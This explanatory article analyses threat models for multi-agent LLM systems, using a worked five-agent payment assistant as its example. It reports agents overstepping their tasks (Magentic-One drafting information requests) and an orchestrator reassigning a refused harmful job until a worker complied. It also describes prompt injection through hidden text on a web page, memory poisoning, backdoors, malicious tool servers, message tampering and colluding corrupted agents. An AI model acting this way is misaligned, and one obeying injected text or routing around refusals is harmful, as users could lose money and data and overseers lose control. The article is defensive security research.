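# Safety of multi-agent LLM systems when an attacker controls some of the agents

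## What is a multi-agent LLM system, and how does an attacker come to control part of it?

A multi-agent LLM system is software in which several agents, each a large language model (LLM) with its own instructions, work together on a task by exchanging messages. Developers use such systems to research questions, write and test code, and run errands for a user. Some of the agents can also send mail, run programs or move money. An attacker who wants the money may need to control only one agent, because the others act on what it sends them.

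### The parts of a system

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system built on a language model that takes in its surroundings, keeps track of state over many turns, plans and carries out actions toward a goal, and changes its environment through tools or messages to other agents. In practice, an agent is a model plus an ordinary program that runs it in a loop. The program gives the model a text, the model writes a continuation, and the program acts on that continuation and adds the result to the text. The loop repeats until the task is done.

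That text is the agent's context. It begins with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions on the agent's role and rules. In an example from Anthropic's guide *Building multi-agent systems* (2026), the system prompt for an agent that manages customer records includes an instruction to verify who owns a record before changing it. A tool is a function, such as a web search, that the program runs when the model writes out the tool's name and inputs. The program then adds the result to the context as text. Privileged tools are those that act on the world, by sending money, running code or deleting files.

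*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, defines such a system as a set of separately addressable participants whose outputs can affect one another. The number of models does not matter, so five agents running on the same model form a multi-agent system. A single agent that drafts, criticizes and revises its own answer does not.

Many systems have an orchestrator, also called a supervisor or planner. It receives the user's request, divides it into subtasks and assigns them to specialized workers. According to the course text *Natural Language Processing* (2026), its system prompt must also include the rules for distributing tasks and the format in which the workers must reply.

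In a system's communication graph, an arrow from agent A to agent B means that A can send messages to B. Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*, built five simulated systems with different graphs. In the travel planner, every agent can write to every other. The software company routes everything through a "CEO" agent, the newspaper has layers of editors and writers, and the debaters speak in a fixed order. Agents can also affect each other without sending messages, through shared memory, which is a store of notes, plans or summaries that more than one agent can read or write. Some stores last for one task and others for months, and an agent may act on an entry long after the agent that wrote it has finished.

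### Why developers divide the work

Anthropic gives three reasons for using several agents. First, models answer worse as their context fills with irrelevant material. A customer-support agent that looks up an order may take in 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) of purchase history it does not need. If a separate agent does the lookup, the support agent receives a summary of 50 to 100 tokens. Second, agents can search in parallel and so cover more material. Third, an agent with twenty or more tools has trouble picking the right one, so splitting the tools among specialized agents helps.

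In the lookup example, the support agent sees only another agent's account of the order history, and this side effect matters for security.

Anthropic found that dividing a task among several agents uses 3 to 10 times as many tokens as giving an equivalent task to a single agent. In describing its own research product, it reported that multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat. It advises most teams to start with one agent, because it has seen some spend months on elaborate designs when a better prompt would have worked as well.

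### How widely companies use them

Adoption of multi-agent systems rose quickly in 2026, though the counts are rough. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG (2026) surveys US business leaders every quarter. Its spring sample included 204 leaders, all at organizations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. In the September survey, 25 percent of organizations were developing or implementing multi-agent systems, up from 6 percent in the previous two quarters. KPMG elsewhere describes the same 25 percent as having deployed such systems, but that is a stronger claim, and the weaker wording is safer to rely on.

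Usage records also show growth. Databricks' *State of AI Agents* (2026), which draws on activity on the company's data platform, reports that multi-agent use among its customers grew 327 percent in four months. Growth that fast can start from a small base. According to SiliconANGLE's *Databricks reports finds surge in AI agent adoption despite governance bottlenecks* (2026), the data cover more than 20,000 customers, only 19 percent of whom had deployed agents at scale, and do not support estimates for companies in general. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, report that 40 percent of McKinsey's respondents at large organizations were scaling up agents, whether single or multiple, compared with 27 percent a year earlier. The share at smaller organizations stayed at 22 percent.

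Individual users use these systems through finished products. In Anthropic's research feature, a lead agent starts several subagents and merges their findings. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026) explains when programmers should hand side tasks to subagents in the company's coding tool.

Surveys of adoption reveal little about how much freedom agents have. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence, now about a year old, from a survey covering 86 deployed systems and interviews with 20 teams. Sixteen of the 20 teams had fixed the sequence of steps in advance, and 68 percent of the surveyed systems ran at most ten steps before a human stepped in. Of the 22 respondents who said how many models they used, 59 percent used more than one, but this does not measure how many systems are multi-agent, since one agent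 can call two models. Sixty-nine percent of the surveyed systems retrieved confidential data, but the interviewed teams put quality ahead of security and relied on limits such as read-only access to keep agents from causing harm.

### An assistant with five agents

The attacks are easier to follow with a small example, adapted from a personal assistant that Nöther and colleagues simulated. In their system, a central planner delegates web research, calendar entries, banking and note-taking to specialist agents.

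| Agent | Work | Tools | Exchanges messages with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Splits up the user's request, assigns the parts, reports back | None | The user and the other four agents |
| Browser | Finds and reads web pages | Web search, page reader | Planner |
| Notes | Saves and looks up notes | A notes file that lasts between sessions | Planner |
| Calendar | Reads and adds appointments | The user's calendar | Planner |
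| Bank | Checks balances and makes payments | Bank transfers (privileged) | Planner |

Here the graph has four two-way links, all to Planner. It would have ten if every agent could write to every other. The notes file serves as shared memory, but the other agents can reach it only through Planner and Notes.

Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay the electrician's invoice and book next year's inspection. Planner sends Browser to read the invoice, which the electrician has put online. Browser returns an amount and an account number. Planner forwards both to Bank, and Bank pays. Planner then has Calendar enter the inspection and Notes save the account number for next time. Bank never reads the invoice and relies on Planner's message, which is based on Browser's.

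### How an agent becomes corrupted

A corrupted agent is one whose behavior the attacker controls. A worst-case threat model assumes the attacker already controls some agents. In a real system, the attacker has to gain that control, and the method determines how much control they get and how long it lasts. Chu sorts attacks by duration. Some work within a single call to the model, some last for a session, some persist across sessions through memory, and some are stored in the model's weights.

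Prompt injection needs the least access. The attacker plants instructions in text that an agent will read as data, such as a web page or an email. This works because the model receives the system prompt, the request from Planner and the page that Browser has just fetched as one continuous text, and only its training inclines it to obey some parts and just read the rest. If the electrician's page contains an instruction to AI assistants, in white letters on a white background, to report a different account number, Browser may do so. The attacker has limited control, though, because they write the instruction in advance, usually cannot see how the agent responds, and cannot adjust if the agent ignores it.

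The effect normally ends with the session, when the planted text drops out of the context, but it lasts longer if some of that text gets into memory. If Planner has Notes save the false account number, next year's payment will also go to the wrong account, even with nothing suspicious left on the page. Chu cites MINJA, a 2025 attack that planted entries in an agent's memory using only ordinary queries, with a success rate of 98.2 percent. That rate measures how often the entries were planted, and they do harm only if a later task retrieves them. Some injected prompts also instruct the agent to copy them into its own messages, which spreads them to other agents.

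A jailbreak is a prompt worded to make a model follow an instruction it would normally refuse. The attacker usually writes to the agent directly, as a user does, and can try new wording after each refusal. This gives the attacker more control than a planted web page does, because they can adjust their instructions each turn, but in both cases the control ends with the conversation unless something is saved to memory. In the five-agent assistant, a user can write only to Planner, the orchestrator, so a jailbreak would compromise Planner first and reach the other agents through the tasks it assigns. Attackers often combine injection and jailbreaking by planting text that contains an instruction and wording it so that the model doesn't refuse. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025) lists published jailbreak methods with success rates above 90 percent,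 measured on models that newer ones have since replaced.

An attacker can install a backdoor in a model by altering its training data or its checkpoint, the file that holds the trained weights. A backdoor is behavior that stays dormant until a chosen trigger appears in the text. Ferrag and colleagues report success rates at or near 100 percent for two such attacks. The attacker must choose the behavior in advance and can change little later, but the backdoor survives restarts, a wiped memory and a rewritten system prompt. It goes away only when the developer replaces or repairs the weights. It also affects every agent that runs on the checkpoint. If all five agents of the assistant share one model, the attacker controls all five, and no honest agents remain to limit the damage.

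Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 17 used closed models hosted by a vendor, so an attacker would have to tamper with the model at the vendor or in some later training step. The danger is greater for teams that download weights or train a model further on data they have not checked.

An attacker who controls a tool has access to the agent for as long as the tool stays connected, across any number of sessions. Many agents now find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for requesting a list of the functions a server offers. The server returns descriptions of these functions, which go into the agent's context. Chu describes a malicious MCP server that looks to the agent like any legitimate provider and hides instructions in those descriptions to siphon off sensitive data. Unlike the author of a poisoned web page, the server's operator sees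 each request the agent makes to it and can tailor each reply. The operator still depends on the model to follow the hidden instructions.

An attacker has the most control when the system admits a third-party agent that the attacker owns. Nöther and colleagues point to emerging marketplaces where people buy and sell agents, and protocols already exist for messages between agents with different owners. The attacker doesn't have to trick such an agent, because its owner picks the model, writes the system prompt, can change both at any moment, and could even type the messages by hand. Control lasts at least until the system expels the agent, and where membership is open, the same owner can return under a new name. Yang and colleagues add that the share of malicious agents in such systems can change while a task runs. This route may still be uncommon. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, only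 about 8 percent of deployed systems mainly served other software, which weakly suggests that few of them dealt with third-party agents in 2025.

In experiments, attackers with more control do not always succeed more often. Nöther and colleagues tried to cause the same kinds of harmful action in several ways, including instructing one agent to manipulate the others and appending a fixed command to the user's request. Across all five simulated systems, the manipulative agent was more successful on five of the six models they tested both ways, and the two methods were equally successful on the sixth. In the personal assistant, however, the appended command was more successful on all six models, with rates of 72 against 54 percent on Mistral-Nemo and 47 against 20 percent on Qwen3. This happened even though, for the manipulative agent, they tried each agent in turn and counted a success if any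 of them managed the action.

A plausible explanation is that the appended command reached the orchestrator as part of the user's own request, whereas a corrupted worker had to persuade the orchestrator. The manipulative agent was also an off-the-shelf model with a hostile prompt, no more capable than the agents it targeted. A skilled attacker with full control of the agent could probably do better.

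### Agents that err, agents that are deceived, and agents under control

Much of the literature doesn't distinguish between these cases. For instance, Nöther and colleagues list hallucination, in which a model makes up a falsehood with no attacker present, among the ways an agent becomes corrupted. The example of the electrician's invoice shows why the distinction is useful.

Browser might misread a digit of the account number. This is an error, because nobody chose the wrong number, and the payment will most likely bounce. Errors can still be alarming. During the development of Magentic-One, a general-purpose system from Microsoft, its agents tried to recruit human help and drafted freedom-of-information requests, simply to get their tasks done.

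An attacker might instead break into the electrician's website and replace the account number on the invoice. Browser then accurately reports the false number, Planner passes it on, and Bank pays the attacker. Every agent has followed its original instructions, so Browser is still an honest agent, though the attacker has deceived it.

In the remaining case, the invoice is genuine, but the attacker controls Browser and has it report a false number. If Planner asks Browser to look again, it can repeat the false number or add that the electrician changed banks last month.

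Reading the page a second time catches most misread digits, but it won't reveal that the page itself was falsified. To detect that, Planner would need an independent source, such as the number that Notes saved last year. A corrupted Browser can't provide that source, because the attacker writes its answers.

Prompt injection falls between deceiving an agent and controlling it. A page with a false number only deceives Browser, while one with a hidden command corrupts it for as long as it obeys. Experimenters draw this line in different places. Some plant a single sentence and others script an agent's behavior for the whole run. Both may call the agent compromised, although the second attacker can do far more.

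The distinction also determines how many agents count as attacker-controlled. When a corrupted Browser gets Bank to pay the wrong account, three agents have contributed to the theft, but the attacker controls only one of the five, because Planner and Bank are honest agents acting on false information.

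## What does a worst-case threat model assume?

A threat model describes what an attacker can do, what they know and what they want. A worst-case threat model sets a limit on the attacker's power and assumes they make the most damaging choice within it, so that researchers can test how the system fares against that choice. In multi-agent systems, the limit is usually the number of agents the attacker can take over, and the attacker chooses which ones.

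*MaMa* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2026) formulates the worst-case threat model as a game between a designer and an attacker. The paper bases an algorithm for automatically designing safer systems on this game, but the game is also useful on its own because it makes every assumption explicit.

### The attacker's side of the game

In this model, a system is a triple (A, T, G), where A is the set of agents, T is the set of tools, and G is the communication graph. Each agent has a name, a short description, a system prompt and a list of assigned tools. A single attacker picks up to ε agents to overwrite and writes the new instructions for all of them, so they can follow a joint plan. The attacker does not change the tools or the graph.

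An episode, written τ, is the full record of one run, with every message and every tool execution. A safety function s turns an episode into a number, and higher means safer. In the experiments a language model acts as judge and gives a rating from 1 to 5. If b is the intact system, the attacker's best response is the altered system a with the lowest average safety:

BR(b) = arg min E[s(τ)] over all systems a with dist(a, b) ≤ ε

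Here dist(a, b) is the number of agents that differ between the two systems. This distance is infinite if the tools or the graph differ, which rules out attacks on either. E is the average over users' tasks and the models' randomness.

"Worst case" describes only the attacker's choice of attack, because each attack is scored by its average over episodes. Suppose one attack causes a disaster, which the judge rates 1, in a tenth of episodes and does nothing in the rest, which the judge rates 5. Its average is 4.6. Another attack causes a minor annoyance every time and averages 4. The formula ranks the second attack as worse, though a user whose money is at risk might consider the first one worse.

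The attacker has somewhat less power in the experiments than in the formula. An agent's list of tools is part of its definition, so the formula, read literally, could let the attacker give Browser the bank-transfer tool. In the experiments, the attacker rewrites only the instructions, and a corrupted Browser still has just its search and page reader. It also runs on the same model, which may drift back to its normal job, a problem that an agent's owner would not have. Nöther and colleagues warn their automated attacker about this drift and advise it to tell the agents to ignore everything else.

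### The designer commits first

The designer wants a system that does good work when nobody attacks it and stays safe when somebody does:

max E[q(τ_b) + η · s(τ_a)] over all designs b, where a is in BR(b)

The function q rates work quality in an episode without an attack, s rates safety in an episode under the attacker's best response, and η is the weight on safety, which is 1 in the experiments.

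This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other sees it before responding. The designer is at a disadvantage because they move first. Suppose Planner can check an account number either against Notes or by sending Browser to search again. A designer who knew which of the two the attacker had taken would rely on the other. But the designer has to choose without knowing, and the attacker sees the choice before picking a target. Software works the same way, since developers release a system and attackers then study it. A design therefore can't depend on staying secret.

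The table applies the game to the five-agent assistant with ε = 1 and invented safety scores. In the revised design, the transfer function itself requires the user's approval before paying an account for the first time.

| Corrupted agent | Safety, original design | Safety, revised design |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 2 | 4 |
| Browser | 2 | 4 |
| Notes | 3 | 3 |
| Calendar | 4 | 4 |
| Bank | 1 | 4 |

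The attacker takes control of Bank in the original design, because Bank holds the transfer tool and can use it without anyone's agreement. In the revised design, the best target is Notes, which can still delete or falsify what the user has saved. Worst-case safety rises from 1 to 3. If the extra questions lower quality from 4.5 to 4, the designer's total with η = 1 still rises from 5.5 to 7, so the revision is worth making. The original design is better for a designer who cares little about safety and sets η below 0.25.

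The approval step still works because it is part of a tool, and this model assumes the attacker can't alter tools. If a sixth agent approved payments instead, the attacker could corrupt that agent too.

The attacker in this game tries to lower safety and ignores quality, and the designer measures quality only when there is no attack. A system that stops working at the first sign of an attack can therefore score very well. The model doesn't cover an attacker who only wants the assistant to stop working, unless the designer includes that harm in s. Nöther and colleagues leave the version in which both sides compete over quality to later work.

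### Why nobody can find the worst attack exactly

With five agents and ε = 1, the attacker has five possible targets. With ten agents and ε = 2, the attacker can choose from 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, which is few enough for a tester to work through. These pairs also cover attacks on a single agent, since the attacker can take a pair and leave one member's instructions unchanged.

The most harmful instructions an attacker could give its agents are hard to find. A typical model's vocabulary holds on the order of 100,000 tokens, so there are about 10^500 possible 100-token instructions for one agent and 10^1000 combinations for two. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but nobody has a way to identify the most harmful of the rest without running them. Models also answer somewhat randomly, so a single run gives only a rough estimate of an attack's average effect.

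Nöther and colleagues have a language model propose 25 attacks on each design. They run each attack once and keep the five that score lowest. They report that trying more than 25 rarely turned up anything worse.

In a large team, an attacker could control too many different subsets of agents for anyone to check them all. Moonshot reports up to 300 sub-agents for its Kimi K2.6 system, a figure cited in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026). Three hundred agents form 44,850 pairs, which is still few enough to check, but an attacker who can control any 30 of them has roughly 10^41 sets to choose from.

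An incomplete search for attacks can overestimate a system's safety but not underestimate it. Any attack it finds shows that the system can be at least that unsafe, but if it finds none, a better attacker might still succeed. For example, when Nöther and colleagues tried six models in the attacker's role on the travel-planning task, the five strongest attacks averaged a safety score of 2.2 with Gemma3 and 4.84 with Mistral-7b, so someone who tested only with Mistral-7b would have thought travel planning almost perfectly safe.

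### What else a threat model has to state

The number ε specifies only how many agents the attacker controls. Yang and colleagues ask that a threat model also specify the attacker's position, capabilities and persistence, and the person and the property that the system is supposed to protect. They distinguish four attacker positions.

| Position | What the attacker controls | In the five-agent assistant |
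|---|---|---|
| Outside content | Content or services outside the system | The electrician's web page |
| User | An authorized user's access | Someone with the user's password, who writes to Planner |
| Member agent | One or more of the agents | The owner of a third-party Browser |
| Infrastructure | Shared components, such as the message router, the stored state or the monitoring | The company that hosts the notes file or relays the messages |

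The attacker in the formal model is a member of the system. The boundaries between positions are a little loose. Yang and colleagues count a system's coordinator as infrastructure, while *MaMa* treats Planner as one more agent that the attacker may choose to control, so two papers can classify the same attack under different positions. Position also doesn't determine capability, since one attacker inside the infrastructure might only read messages and another might rewrite them.

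The attacker's knowledge makes a large difference when agents vote or pool their answers. Wang, Chen and Gong (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, study a system in which a manager agent gives the same subtask to several agents and merges their replies. Their attacker always knows everything about the agents it controls, but may or may not know the honest agents' replies, the rule for merging replies, or which model the manager runs on. Wang and colleagues concede that an attacker will seldom see every honest reply, but they include that case because it gives a lower bound on security, meaning that the system should do at least as well against an attacker who knows less. The attacker can partly make up for missing knowledge by building a copy of the target system, testing false replies on it and refining the ones that work.

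The same paper assumes that corrupted agents collude. If a corrupted Browser and a corrupted Notes report different false account numbers, Planner has a reason to stop, but if they report the same one, Planner seems to have confirmation from an independent source. A test in which each corrupted agent acts alone can therefore make a cross-check look better than it is.

In the formal model, the attacker controls the chosen agents for only one episode, which the experiments cap at 50 messages and tool executions. Suppose an attack plants a false account number in Notes for next year's invoice. The theft would happen in a later episode that the experiments don't run, so the attack lowers the score only if the judge penalizes the note itself.

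Wang and colleagues distinguish attackers who want a particular wrong answer (a targeted attack) from those who will accept any wrong answer (an untargeted attack). *Comprehensive Vulnerability Analysis is Necessary for Trustworthy LLM-MAS* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2025) sorts attackers' goals by the kind of harm: harmful actions, exhausted resources, worse performance and leaked private data. A worst-case result covers only the harms that the safety function counts. In *MaMa*'s personal assistant, the judge checks for harmful or deleted notes, harmful searches, unrequested appointments and unrequested payments. The list doesn't include leaks, although the test data include a stored password.

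#### How to count the corrupted agents

A threat model also has to specify whether the set of corrupted agents is fixed. The formal model keeps it fixed for the length of the episode. *PropGuard* (2026) instead starts with a subset of agents whose prompts, memory or tool outputs the attacker has tampered with, and tracks how the attacker's influence spreads to the others. Yang and colleagues add that some systems create new agents during a run or let outsiders join. In such systems, a claim such as "safe with up to a fifth of agents corrupted" means little unless the threat model defines who counts as a member and how new members join.

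Even when the set of corrupted agents is fixed, its size can be limited in more than one way. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) sets the limit per neighborhood, so that no agent outside the corrupted set may have more than F corrupted neighbors. This suits systems without a center, where each agent has to decide for itself which neighbors to believe. It gives odd results on a star-shaped graph such as the five-agent assistant, where Calendar's only neighbor is Planner. With F = 1, an attacker could control Planner, Browser, Notes and Bank at once, because Calendar would still have only one corrupted neighbor. A budget of ε = 1 allows only one of the five, so a limit of one in one paper may not be comparable with a limit of one in another.

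### Changing the messages instead of the agents

An attacker can also alter the messages between agents without altering the agents themselves. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who can intercept and change only the messages sent to one victim agent. The attacker can't alter the agents or tools, and knows the task but not the communication graph or the models. The attacker uses a separate language model to read each intercepted message, assess how well its last attempt worked and write a new instruction for the victim.

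This attacker's goals included shifting a multiple-choice answer by four letters, adding a function to a program that scans the user's files, and getting the system to refuse all requests. With GPT-4o agents on two common frameworks, the attack succeeded more than 40 percent of the time in every setting and more than 70 percent in most. Results on complete applications varied more. In MetaGPT, a simulated software company that passes work down a line of agents, the success rate ranged from 76 to 100 percent. In ChatDev, which also predefines the goal and output of each phase, the success rate was zero when the victim was the chief executive or the product officer, and between 45 and 69 percent when it was either of the two agents involved in the coding.

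The victim agent keeps its own model and instructions, so the attacker has to persuade it. In one setting, He and colleagues raised the success rate on the multiple-choice goal from 19.5 to 40.7 percent by making the attacker's wording more persuasive. An attacker who controls the agent only has to persuade the other agents.

The attack also works on models newer than GPT-4o. In *MIRROR*, Lun, Kolte and colleagues (2026) rebuilt it from its published description because no official code was available. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in MetaGPT and no defense, their version succeeded on 90 percent of one set of programming tasks and on all of another. They treat the exact rates as indicative, because a reconstruction may differ from the original.

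Tampering with a single link gives an attacker less power than controlling an agent. Someone who can rewrite what Planner sends to Bank can have Bank pay the wrong account, just as a corrupted Planner could, but can't change what Planner tells Browser. Someone at a gateway that relays all the traffic, however, can rewrite the messages of all five agents, which no attacker with ε = 1 can do.

The two attacks also call for different defenses. A digital signature, a code that only the sender can produce and the receiver can check, would let Bank detect changes to Planner's message. It would not protect Bank from a corrupted Planner, which could sign false messages. According to *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), messages between agents typically carry no such authentication, and agents often recognize each other only by role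 descriptions and the flow of the conversation, which an attacker can fake.

Ordinary web encryption protects a message only between one machine and the next, and Lun and colleagues consider systems whose agents communicate through outside gateways that decrypt each message before passing it on. Their defense sends the message along several routes, some of which carry only a short digital fingerprint of it, and the receiver accepts the version that a majority of routes support. With five routes, attacks never succeeded when the attacker controlled two and always succeeded when the attacker controlled three, as the design predicts. The scheme does not protect against a corrupted sender, because all five routes then carry the same false message.

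Some researchers assume that the attacker must avoid detection. In *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents*, by Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), the attacker controls some of the links over many rounds, and every altered message must get past a language model that checks for anything out of character. *Lie Rarely, Lie Big* (2026) studies a team of surveying robots that can re-measure each other's readings, though doing so uses resources. The corrupted robot must report only what an honest one plausibly might. When the team checks too little, the most damaging strategy is to falsify a few readings by a large amount, choosing those the others are least likely to check. For the assistant, that would mean reporting every regular bill correctly and falsifying one large payment to a firm the user has never paid before.

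### Does safety against this attacker carry over to weaker ones?

Nöther and colleagues argue that a system that stays safe against the attacker they model will probably also stay safe against weaker attackers and during rare failures. If they are right, a designer can prepare for that one attacker instead of many.

Suppose the ε-agent attacker can cause anything a weaker attacker can, using the same messages and tool calls. Then it can harm the system at least as much as the weaker attacker can, so a design that keeps average safety above 3 against the ε-agent attacker must also do so against the weaker one.

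Prompt injection through a single agent meets this condition because a fully corrupted Browser could write anything that Browser writes after reading a poisoned page. This holds even when Browser is honest but misled by a false account number on the page. It also holds if the injected text spreads from Browser to Planner and Notes, since a corrupted Browser could have sent them the same text, and the safety score already includes whatever honest agents do in response.

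The condition fails when an attack enters at more than ε agents. If Browser and Notes both open the same poisoned document, a guarantee for ε = 1 no longer applies. This is more likely when agents share parts. For example, a backdoor in a model that all five agents run on enters at all five. Wang and colleagues note that if a party running several agents turns hostile, all of its agents can be malicious. Lun and colleagues make a similar point about message routes. They conclude that five routes through a single provider offer no protection if someone compromises that provider, but five routes split two, two and one among three providers can withstand the loss of any one provider. A designer should therefore find the largest group of agents that could fail together before choosing ε = 1.

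Attacks on tools and infrastructure also break the condition, because the formula excludes them. The revised assistant depends on its transfer function and the user's answer. A corrupted agent could not change either one, but an attacker who alters the function bypasses the approval step, and a thief with the user's password can approve the payment. A malicious user also chooses the task, whereas the formula averages over ordinary tasks.

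Even where imitation is possible in principle, the search may have missed the worst attack. This seems to have happened with the personal assistant in the same researchers' earlier benchmark, where a command appended to the user's request caused harm more often than a manipulative agent did. A corrupted Planner could have done anything that an honest Planner did on reading that command, so the corrupted agents caused harm less often only because nobody had found the best instructions for them.

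*MaMa* tests whether a system designed to withstand a corrupted agent also resists a weaker attack, hidden instructions in tool outputs. In travel planning, the share of successful attacks fell from 21 percent with standard safeguards to under 1 percent with this design. In the personal assistant it fell from 46 to 24 percent, and in code generation only from 10.3 to 9.7 percent. Marking tool outputs as data and telling agents to ignore any instructions inside the marks is much simpler, and it did at least as well in code generation, where it brought the share to 7.9 percent. The protection therefore carries over unevenly, and a designer who worries about prompt injection still has to test for it.

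### Is the assumption too strong?

Critics can fairly object that few real attackers will rewrite the instructions of several agents at once and coordinate them. Nöther and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker needs far more influence over a system than attackers in earlier work, and they expect this to limit misuse of their method. Most known routes into a system, such as a poisoned page or a malicious tool, give the attacker much less influence.

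Preparing for such an attacker also reduces performance. Systems redesigned to withstand one corrupted agent worked about as well as systems built for quality alone, but quality fell as the number of corrupted agents rose. When Nöther and colleagues designed personal assistants against one, two and three corrupted agents, the quality ratings were 3.4, 3.2 and 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 5. For code generation, they were 3.6, 3.0 and 2.8. An assistant rated 1.5 fails at most of what its user asks, so few people would keep using it just because it is safer.

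Defenders of the worst-case assumption usually reply that it also covers failures with no attacker behind them. If the Bank agent misreads a message and sends ten times the right amount, a corrupted Bank could have done the same, so a design that contains the damage from a corrupted Bank also contains the damage from this mistake. Lee and colleagues call an agent Byzantine if it sends unreliable information, whether an attacker directs it or it is merely wrong, because the other agents can't tell which. In their main experiment with seven agents, the limit of three Byzantine agents (F = 3) covers one attacker and two weaker models that make honest mistakes.

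This reply is sound for isolated mistakes. If each of five agents fails independently in 1 percent of tasks, two or more fail together in about one task in a thousand, so ε = 1 covers nearly every task. But agents that run on the same model tend to misread the same sentence in the same way. If their failures always coincided, all five would fail together in one task in a hundred, and ε = 1 would cover none of those cases. Honest mistakes also aren't targeted at the system's weakest point, so a designer who worries only about mistakes can use less demanding checks.

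The worst-case assumption is therefore easiest to justify when ε is small and for agents that have access to privileged tools. A payment to a stranger's account may be impossible to recover, and asking the user to approve each new account takes a few seconds. A wrong calendar entry means the user has to make a phone call, and it would be hard to justify slowing down the whole assistant to prevent that.

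## How does this differ from attacking a single model?

Someone who attacks a single model works from outside, by changing what the model reads. In the worst-case threat model for multi-agent systems, the attacker already controls part of the system. To compare the two fairly, the single model should be an agent with all the tools that the multi-agent system has. A chatbot without tools can't make payments, so any system that can would look dangerous by comparison.

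### The two threat models compared

| | One agent with all the tools | Several agents, some corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker enters | The user's prompt, or documents and tool results that the agent reads | Also at any agent, link or shared store inside the system |
| Form of the attack | Text, written in advance or reworded after each refusal | A participant that reads messages and answers them |
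| Limit on the attacker | Number of attempts, amount of planted text, knowledge of the model | Number of agents controlled (ε), with whatever tools and links those agents have |
| Boundary to defend | Between the agent and the outside world | Also between any two agents that exchange messages or share memory |
| What should stay safe | The agent's answers and actions | Also relations between agents, such as the independence of their votes |

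The form of the attack differs less than the table suggests, since users who jailbreak a chatbot and operators of malicious tool servers also adapt their attacks. A corrupted agent has a further advantage because the other agents expect instructions or results from it, and some of them, like Bank, have no one else to ask.

The limits on the attacker are measured in different units. One attacker may have 50 attempts at a single agent, and another may control one of five agents. Nobody can say which attacker is stronger, so success rates against the two can't be compared.

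For a developer, the most important difference is the boundary between the system and the outside. With a single agent, a filter can check everything that comes in from outside. In the five-agent assistant, the same filter would check the user's request and the web pages, but not what Browser then writes to Planner. The developer could add filters on the internal links, but a message with an amount and an account number looks the same whether or not the account belongs to the electrician.

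### Properties that exist only between agents

A multi-agent system should protect some properties that a single agent can't have, such as independence between agents. If three agents check an invoice and all approve it, their agreement is stronger evidence than one approval only if they judged independently. Two corrupted agents that secretly coordinate destroy that independence, even if every message they send is well formed.

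Limits on delegated authority also apply only when there are at least two agents. Suppose Calendar has no permission to make payments. If it gets Planner to have Bank make one, it has used a power that nobody gave it, even though Planner only passed on a request and Bank only used its own tool. Yang and colleagues describe an attack of this kind, in which outside content passes through trusted agents until it reaches one that can write code or send email. Each handoff looks valid to the agent that receives it, so detecting the violation requires tracing where the instruction came from and what the original permission was for.

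With several agents, private information can also leak from one agent to another. The user may want Bank to know the account balance but not Calendar. If Planner mentions the balance to Calendar, it has leaked, even if the final answer to the user is correct. Several agents may also each hold a piece of information that is harmless alone but reveals something private when combined. A tester who reads only final answers will miss both kinds of leak.

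### Four roles that interaction can play in a failure

A multi-agent system can fail for reasons unrelated to the number of agents. Yang and colleagues therefore distinguish four roles that interaction can play in a failure. The test for three of them is to remove the interaction, for example by giving one agent the same input and all the tools, and see what happens to the failure.

An **inherited** failure is much the same as a failure in a single model. Suppose hidden text on the electrician's page gets the assistant to pay a false account. If a single agent with a page reader and a bank tool would have paid it just as often, the attack is ordinary prompt injection, even though it took place in a multi-agent system.

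An **amplified** failure can happen with one agent, but interaction between agents makes it more likely, longer-lasting, more harmful or more widespread. In *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting*, Arora, Joel and colleagues (2025) tested harmful requests, which a single agent sometimes carries out, on five multi-agent designs built with three common frameworks. In one example, the orchestrator recognized that a request was malicious, but the worker received only a small piece of the task, could not see its purpose, and completed it. They conclude that a system is less robust when its orchestrator hands out only single steps, such as clicking a button, because no worker sees enough of the task to object.

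In another of their examples, the orchestrator passed on the whole request and a worker refused, so the orchestrator gave the job to a different worker, which did it. Retrying like this can make a harmful request much more likely to succeed. If each of five workers refuses the request 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all five refuse is 0.9^5, or 59 percent. An orchestrator that tries up to five workers would then get the job done 41 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent if it asked only one. Workers that share a model would tend to refuse the same requests, so the real increase would probably be smaller.

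A failure **created by composition**, such as the pooled private information, disappears when the parts are separated, because each part is harmless alone.

An **inherently multi-agent** failure damages a relation between agents, as when two corrupted agents coordinate their votes but present them as independent. To test for such a failure, the experimenter has to keep the group and vary the relation. The group is needed because a lone agent has no vote to corrupt. The relation can be varied by comparing corrupted agents that can coordinate with corrupted agents that can't.

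### Harmless fragments that combine

*Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) tests an attack made of two parts that each look harmless. A client agent acts as the orchestrator, splitting the user's request into segments and sending each one to a remote agent that someone else may run. The attacker writes the request and puts a phrase, called the key, in one segment. The attacker has also added text to the prompt template of one remote agent. The attack works only if the segment with the key reaches the agent with the altered template.

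The attacker can't choose which agent gets a segment. Arif and colleagues simulate the choice with a simple rule:

P(compromised agent receives the segment) = αA + ρAK, capped at 1

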